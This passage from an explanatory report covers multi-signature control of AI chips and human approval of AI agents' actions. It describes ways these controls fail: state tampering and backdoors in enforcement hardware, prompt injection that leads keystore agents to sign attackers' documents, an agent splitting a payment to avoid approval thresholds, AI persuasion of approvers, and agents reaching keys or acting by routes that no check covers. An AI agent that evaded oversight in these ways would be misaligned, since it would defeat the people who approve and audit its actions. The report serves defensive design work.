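If one signature is enough, no approver can block the others by refusing to sign, but cheating is easier. Suppose all four later agree to the lower limit. China could sign the new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre, whose chips could not detect that newer rules existed. The United States could do the same. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting documents, though they leave the details to future research.

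If changes need only three of the four signatures, the other three signers can impose the new limit without the United States. American owners who don't install the new rules will lose full use of their chips when the old ones expire. The same three signers could also remove the United States from the list of approvers, unless changing that list requires all four signatures.

### Tampering by states

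A state has the chips in its own buildings and can assign thousands of experts to opening them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues, who include several hardware security researchers, also treat physical attacks by states as an open challenge.

Petrie and Aarne reply that the protection only has to make cheating not worthwhile. Training a leading model secretly would mean opening thousands of chips, and inspectors could look for damaged enclosures. This is a reasonable answer for large training runs but a much weaker one for the theft of a model, where one opened chip may be enough. It also doesn't deter a state that breaks the agreement openly. For that case, they suggest that chips destroy their own circuits, for example with a voltage surge, when they detect tampering.

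A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because a state could use it to free all its chips from the rules without opening any of them. If changes need consensus, that state could then veto the fix. Aarne and Petrie concede that the risk of such a one-sided advantage might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

They think that an agreement without enforced rules, in which chips only prove what they have done, would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once, whereas under enforced rules it would first have to unlock its own chips. Their model sets the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of winning an unrestricted AI race at V. If q is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, cheating doesn't pay as long as

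V × (1 − q) × w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (V = 1.5) and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the first state to cheat would need a better than 74% chance of winning to gain from it. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance is enough. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much states value winning.

### Backdoors

A state or manufacturer could hide a flaw in the guarantee processor before anyone installs it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a related objection to the Chip Security Act, arguing that mandatory location checks would give attackers new ways into American chips.

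Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole design and having rival states justify every choice to one another. If the states still didn't trust the result, each of two blocs could build its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%. This arrangement is a 2-of-2 threshold, so a backdoor in one processor couldn't loosen the rules, but either bloc might be able to stop the chip.

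Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, and over 99% if there were 5,000. If there were only one, the chance would be 0.1%. These are the chances of detection only if inspectors would recognise a backdoor when they saw one.

### Stolen keys and lost keys

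A thief who obtained a quorum of the approvers' keys could sign an update that removed every restriction, and owners who wanted unrestricted chips would install it. The thief could also replace the list of signers. Chips that installed the new list would then accept only updates signed by the thief, and the approvers would have the same problem as the manufacturer of the million electricity meters.

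Using stolen keys to disable chips would be harder, because owners would first have to install the harmful update. A thief might persuade them by presenting it as a routine security fix.

Destroying the keys would disable chips without their owners' cooperation. If nobody could sign new rules or extensions, every chip would stop or revert to the fallback when its current rules expired. Under a consensus rule, losing a single approver's key would prevent all further changes, including the one needed to replace the lost key. The remaining approvers might still be able to extend the old rules, but any security hole in those rules would stay open.

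To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them. This protects against loss only if the threshold allows for a missing signer. If states insisted on consensus, each could reduce the risk of loss by splitting its own key among several custodians.

Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an attacker might also misuse tamper protection by setting off its destructive components to disable hardware. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and their response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

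### Abuse by the quorum

The approvers could misuse their power without stealing anything. They might hold back a competitor's chips or demand reports on what companies were doing. Signature checks can't prevent this, because the signatures would be genuine.

Aarne and Petrie offer several safeguards: the rules would apply only to specialised AI chips and not to personal devices, changes would need the consent of rival states, and a fallback ruleset would protect some uses. They also point out that governments convinced that AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology would probably impose controls anyway, and that the controls they propose could be more open and less intrusive.

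Requiring rival states to consent to the rules protects well against rules that favour one state, but it does little for people whose interests all the approvers are willing to ignore, such as companies that would prefer not to report to any government. The fallback would help them most, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions. Using the chips only for verification avoids most of the problem because the owner can refuse to provide a report, but a state that wanted to break the agreement could also refuse.

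### What the designs take from ceremonies and military custody

Producing the chips would be much like holding a root key ceremony. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in the factories, staff from each major bloc on site, tamper-evident packaging for shipments and a published design. Unlike IANA's outside witnesses, these observers would come from rival governments and have a strong reason to look for cheating.

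The designs specify much less about how each approver should guard its own private key. A state could announce that a committee controls its key even if one official can use it alone, and the signatures would look the same either way. A filmed ceremony with foreign witnesses would give the other approvers some evidence of how the state generated the key and who was supposed to control it.

The designs borrow from military practice the separation between the people who have the equipment and those who can authorise its use. The owner of the chips can't sign a licence, and the approvers who can sign have no chips of their own in the owner's building. A chip that receives nothing from its approvers eventually stops, whereas the single-vote timer on Minuteman missiles lets a launch go ahead if nobody objects.

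The owner of a restricted chip also has less choice than the operator of a DNS resolver, who can replace the trust anchor or stop checking signatures. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly, and the enclosure is meant to stop the owner from changing them.

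## Keys that approve individual actions by AI agents

Governments that approve chip rules would have weeks or months to consider each signature. Signing ceremonies for the domain name root take place four times a year, with at least nine people in the room. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending emails or paying bills, works much faster. At ten actions a minute, it takes 4,800 actions in an eight-hour day.

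Nobody can check that many actions by hand. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median decision took 33 seconds with a screen that explained the consequences. At that speed, one approver would need 44 hours to review a single day's requests, and three approvers would need 133 hours in total.

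### A root that delegates

The usual solution is delegation. The DNS root's two keys already work this way. The KSK approves a ZSK for up to 21 days at a time, and the ZSK signs the data. For an agent, a closely held root key would approve a narrow, short-lived grant of authority. The agent would act alone within that grant, and only exceptional actions would need human approval.

Some program then has to decide which actions are exceptional. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order, in which the program blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a low-risk list and sends the rest to a person. The program classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. A payment on a public blockchain belongs in the strictest class because nobody can reverse it once it is final (Algithami, *Autonomous Agents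 on Blockchains*, 2026).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle class of actions, in which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels within perhaps 30 seconds. Like any delay, this helps only if someone is watching.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Only one program, the payment gateway, can access the bank account. It checks every signature, starting from the directors' public keys, which are its trust anchors.

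| Level | Who signs | What the signature permits | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Three of five directors | Names three finance managers and limits what they can delegate | Six months |
| Mandate | Two of the three managers | Payments to listed suppliers, up to $2,000 each and $20,000 a day | Seven days |
| Task credential | A server, automatically | Up to five payments under the mandate | 15 minutes |
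| Exception | Two of the three managers | One exact payment outside the mandate | One hour or one use |

If the agent makes 400 payments a week and 12 of them fall outside the mandate, the managers give two signatures for the mandate and two for each exception, or 26 in total. If two managers had to sign every payment, they would give 800.

The current mandate runs from Monday to Sunday. On Wednesday a manager notices that the agent has begun paying a listed supplier for goods that nobody ordered. Granting a mandate takes two managers, but any one manager can revoke it, because a late payment usually does less harm than a false one. The gateway refuses further payments as soon as it receives the revocation, so the company loses at most Wednesday's $20,000. Without the revocation, it could lose $100,000 by Sunday.

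If the revocation reaches the server but not the gateway, the agent can still use its last task credential for five payments, or $10,000. A manager who revoked mandates out of spite could interrupt payments, but the other two managers could sign a new mandate. The directors don't have to do anything, and the trust anchors stay the same.

A $9,000 bill should go to two managers for approval, but the agent could avoid this by paying it in five parts of $1,800. Ronin's limit on each withdrawal had the same gap. The gateway therefore also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier.

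### Keystores, mandates and delegation records

Researchers published designs for several parts of such a system in 2026, including a keystore, a device that signs for the agent without giving it the key. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) built a prototype and attacked it with prompt injection, which hides instructions for the model in a document it reads. Keeping the key in hardware didn't stop the agent from misusing it. With the prototype's other checks turned off, the agent signed the attacker's document in 22% of 72 trials.

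The most effective check is a commitment that the agent's operator makes before the agent reads anything. The operator registers the hash of the document to be signed, and the keystore software rejects every other document. Each session also ends after 15 signatures or 300 seconds. Across 144 trials, including attempts to steal the key, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the protections and never with them.

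An operator who tells an agent to sign whatever needs signing in an inbox can't register a document's hash in advance, so the prototype requests a person's approval instead. A second language model screens these requests first, but it approved the wrong document in all 60 trials in which the attackers gave that document a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". The prototype still blocked such attacks when it had to request a person's approval, but no person took part in the tests. Malicious requests timed out, and the test software automatically approved legitimate ones. The tests therefore confirm that the prototype requests approval, but they didn't measure whether a busy operator would answer correctly.

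*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a mandate similar to the one in the example. A person signs the mandate with a passkey, the kind of key pair that phones and laptops use for logging in. The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent but can't add to it. For an action that needs fresh approval, the approver's phone shows only that action, and the signature can't be reused for another action. Each mandate has one approver, so a company that wanted approval from two of three managers would have to extend the design.

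Investigators also need to know how an instruction reached the agent that carried it out. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record that starts with a person's authorisation and gains an entry each time one agent hands the task to another. The record expires after 24 hours by default. In the current version, the same issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry doesn't prove that the named agent took part. Two people can authorise a task by issuing linked records one after the other, and simultaneous m-of-n approval is planned for the next version. The record states what the person allowed, but other software must enforce those limits.

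Qin and colleagues built signer quorums for robot software that control what a robot can install rather than each movement it makes. A 3-of-3 check takes 2.46 times as long as a single-signature check but is still fast. In a separate test, checking 1,000 single-signature packages took about 74 milliseconds, so checking three signatures would take roughly 0.2 milliseconds per package. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that waiting for supervisors may take longer than the cryptography. A supervisor who replied after a minute would take about 300,000 times as long as the three-signature check.

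| Design | What exists | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sambrook and Sovio | A working prototype, run on a software imitation of an HSM and on a real security chip | Attacks on agents, without human approvers |
| Ganesan | A design on paper | Nothing yet |
| Dalugoda | Downloadable software, and an individual's draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF | No attack trials, only a security argument |
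| Qin and colleagues | Working software with an optional quorum | Simulated attacks, without a stolen key that the robot still trusted |

### Approving is different from signing

In the example, the managers approve payments with their own keys, and the gateway counts their signatures. Suppose the company instead pays from a digital wallet whose single key is split among three servers, any two of which can sign. The company now has two quorums, the managers who decide whether to make a payment and the servers that compute the signature for it.

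In *ChainIT Transaction Truth*, a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) stress that the authority to approve a payment is independent of holding key shares, so a person can have either without the other.

If the company mistakes the servers' quorum for an approval quorum, it may tell its auditors that every payment needs two of three parties, when all three are servers that sign whatever the agent sends. An attacker who deceives the agent then gets a valid signature without any person approving the payment. The opposite mistake is to collect approvals from two managers in an app while one server holds the whole wallet key. That server's administrator can make payments without asking the managers.

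Confusing approval rights with key shares also causes trouble when people leave. Taking a manager off the approval list doesn't cancel any key share they hold, and refreshing the shares doesn't remove their right to approve.

A threshold can also hide how few people are involved. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a 2-of-3 rule for releasing money to pay for an agent's work. The possible signers are the human customer, the customer's AI assistant, and an underwriter that covers the risk. The assistant must always sign, along with either of the others. The underwriter can therefore sign instead of the customer, and if the underwriter's approval is also automatic, no person approves the payment.

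To connect the two quorums, Tacl and colleagues have the approvers sign a hash of the exact payment. The wallet recomputes the hash and signs only if it matches. If the key is split across servers, each server should check the approvals itself, because otherwise whoever controls the coordinating machine can skip the check. Matching hashes still don't show that the approvers understood the payment. At Bybit, three genuine signers approved a payment that their screens had misrepresented.

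### Whether approvers understand the request

An agent's request can look harmless when the problem arose in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an outside auditor to see only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse based on the request alone.

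In the study, each of 80 volunteers saw 12 requests on one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The last column below uses the binomial model to estimate how often at least two of three approvers would accept a harmful request if they made mistakes independently. This estimate isn't from the study.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Harmful requests passed by two of three |
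|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 57% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 40% |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 25% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 15% |

When approvers see only a short description, a 2-of-3 quorum does slightly worse than one person, because each approver is wrong more often than right about harmful requests. Better information helps both the individual and the quorum. The real benefit of a quorum is probably smaller than the table shows, since a request that misleads one approver is likely to mislead the others.

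Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. After adjustment, the consequence screen outperformed the full log by about 8 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no advantage. The volunteers had good reason to be alert, because half of the requests were harmful. A manager who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them.

### Fatigue

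People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any commands.

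Standing rules are meant to reduce approval requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

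The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that the agent carried out. The example's mandate would have the same weakness if the managers left most payments to be decided as exceptions.

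*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from users' habits and stop asking about actions they always approve. That may be reasonable for web searches, but for payments it could turn a tired manager's habit of approving requests into a permanent permission. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype, by contrast, doesn't limit how many requests reach a person, so an attacker could send enough to wear the person down.

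### Persuasion

An agent could also argue for the approval it needs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments in which people stated their view of a British policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared in advance. In another experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a children's charity.

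The AI systems' advantage seems to come from giving more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

These participants were giving opinions or donating part of a £1 bonus, and none was responsible for a signing key. An approver with a duty to refuse bad requests may be harder to persuade. But an approver who chats with an agent reads the same kind of quickly produced, well-informed text, often about a system the agent knows better than the approver does. Requiring more approvers adds little protection if they all read the same argument.

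The simplest precaution is to keep the agent out of the conversation. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records what the agent did and writes the description from that record. A strict length limit would help less, because the restricted AI system still matched the coached debaters. It is unclear how much a waiting period would help. Most of the change in opinion had disappeared five to ten months later, but the researchers didn't measure it after a day or a week.

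### The case for a few slow approvals

These findings favour asking people rarely and giving them time. If each of the 26 weekly signatures in the example took five minutes, the three managers would together spend just over two hours a week on them. They could telephone a new supplier or compare the request with the contract, which nobody could do for 800 signatures. Each request could show the exact payment, the rule it falls outside and the steps that led to it.

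Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough on its own. People who had fewer decisions to make, but no more time and no better descriptions, still made bad ones. It would probably help more to forbid some actions outright, so that a busy approver can't allow them.

Asking for approval less often also means delegating more decisions to the agent. An attacker who knows that payments above $2,000 need a manager's approval will stay below that amount, so the company depends on its automatic limits for most of its protection. *AuthGuard-R* recommends that supervisors approve only low-risk actions in advance, and that each high-risk approval apply to one robot, one version of its mission and a fixed period.

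Slow approval best suits actions that can be delayed, such as an unusual payment to a supplier who can wait a day. Actions as urgent as stopping a robot that is about to hit someone can't wait for two signatures. They need a rule that people have approved in advance, or a stop button that needs no quorum.

### Actions that no device checks

A signature requirement works only where some device or program will not act without it. The gateway can reject an unsigned payment, but it cannot stop an agent from emailing an employee and persuading them to make the payment from another account.

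Many of an agent's actions need no key. Ganesan acknowledges that an agent can edit local files without a credential, so the authenticator never has to sign anything. If a colleague later runs a program the agent has edited, it runs with the colleague's permissions. An agent that has legitimately read a confidential document can also repeat its contents in an ordinary message. Rules built into AI chips could limit how much computing the agent gets, but they wouldn't normally distinguish that message from a harmless one.

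A device that can check signatures may not require them. The robot software from Qin and colleagues installs unsigned packages after a warning unless the operator turns on a strict mode. Sambrook and Sovio warn of a similar gap. An agent that can run commands on a computer with direct access to the signing key can obtain signatures without passing any of their checks.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, 2026) specifies how a system should decide whether to permit one exact action. It lists "complete mediation", which means that every route to an action passes through the check, among the things the specification doesn't guarantee. In the example, the company would have to find and remove every other way for the agent to reach the bank, including saved passwords, old access tokens and other agents with broader permissions. It would have to repeat the search whenever it gave the agent a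 new tool.
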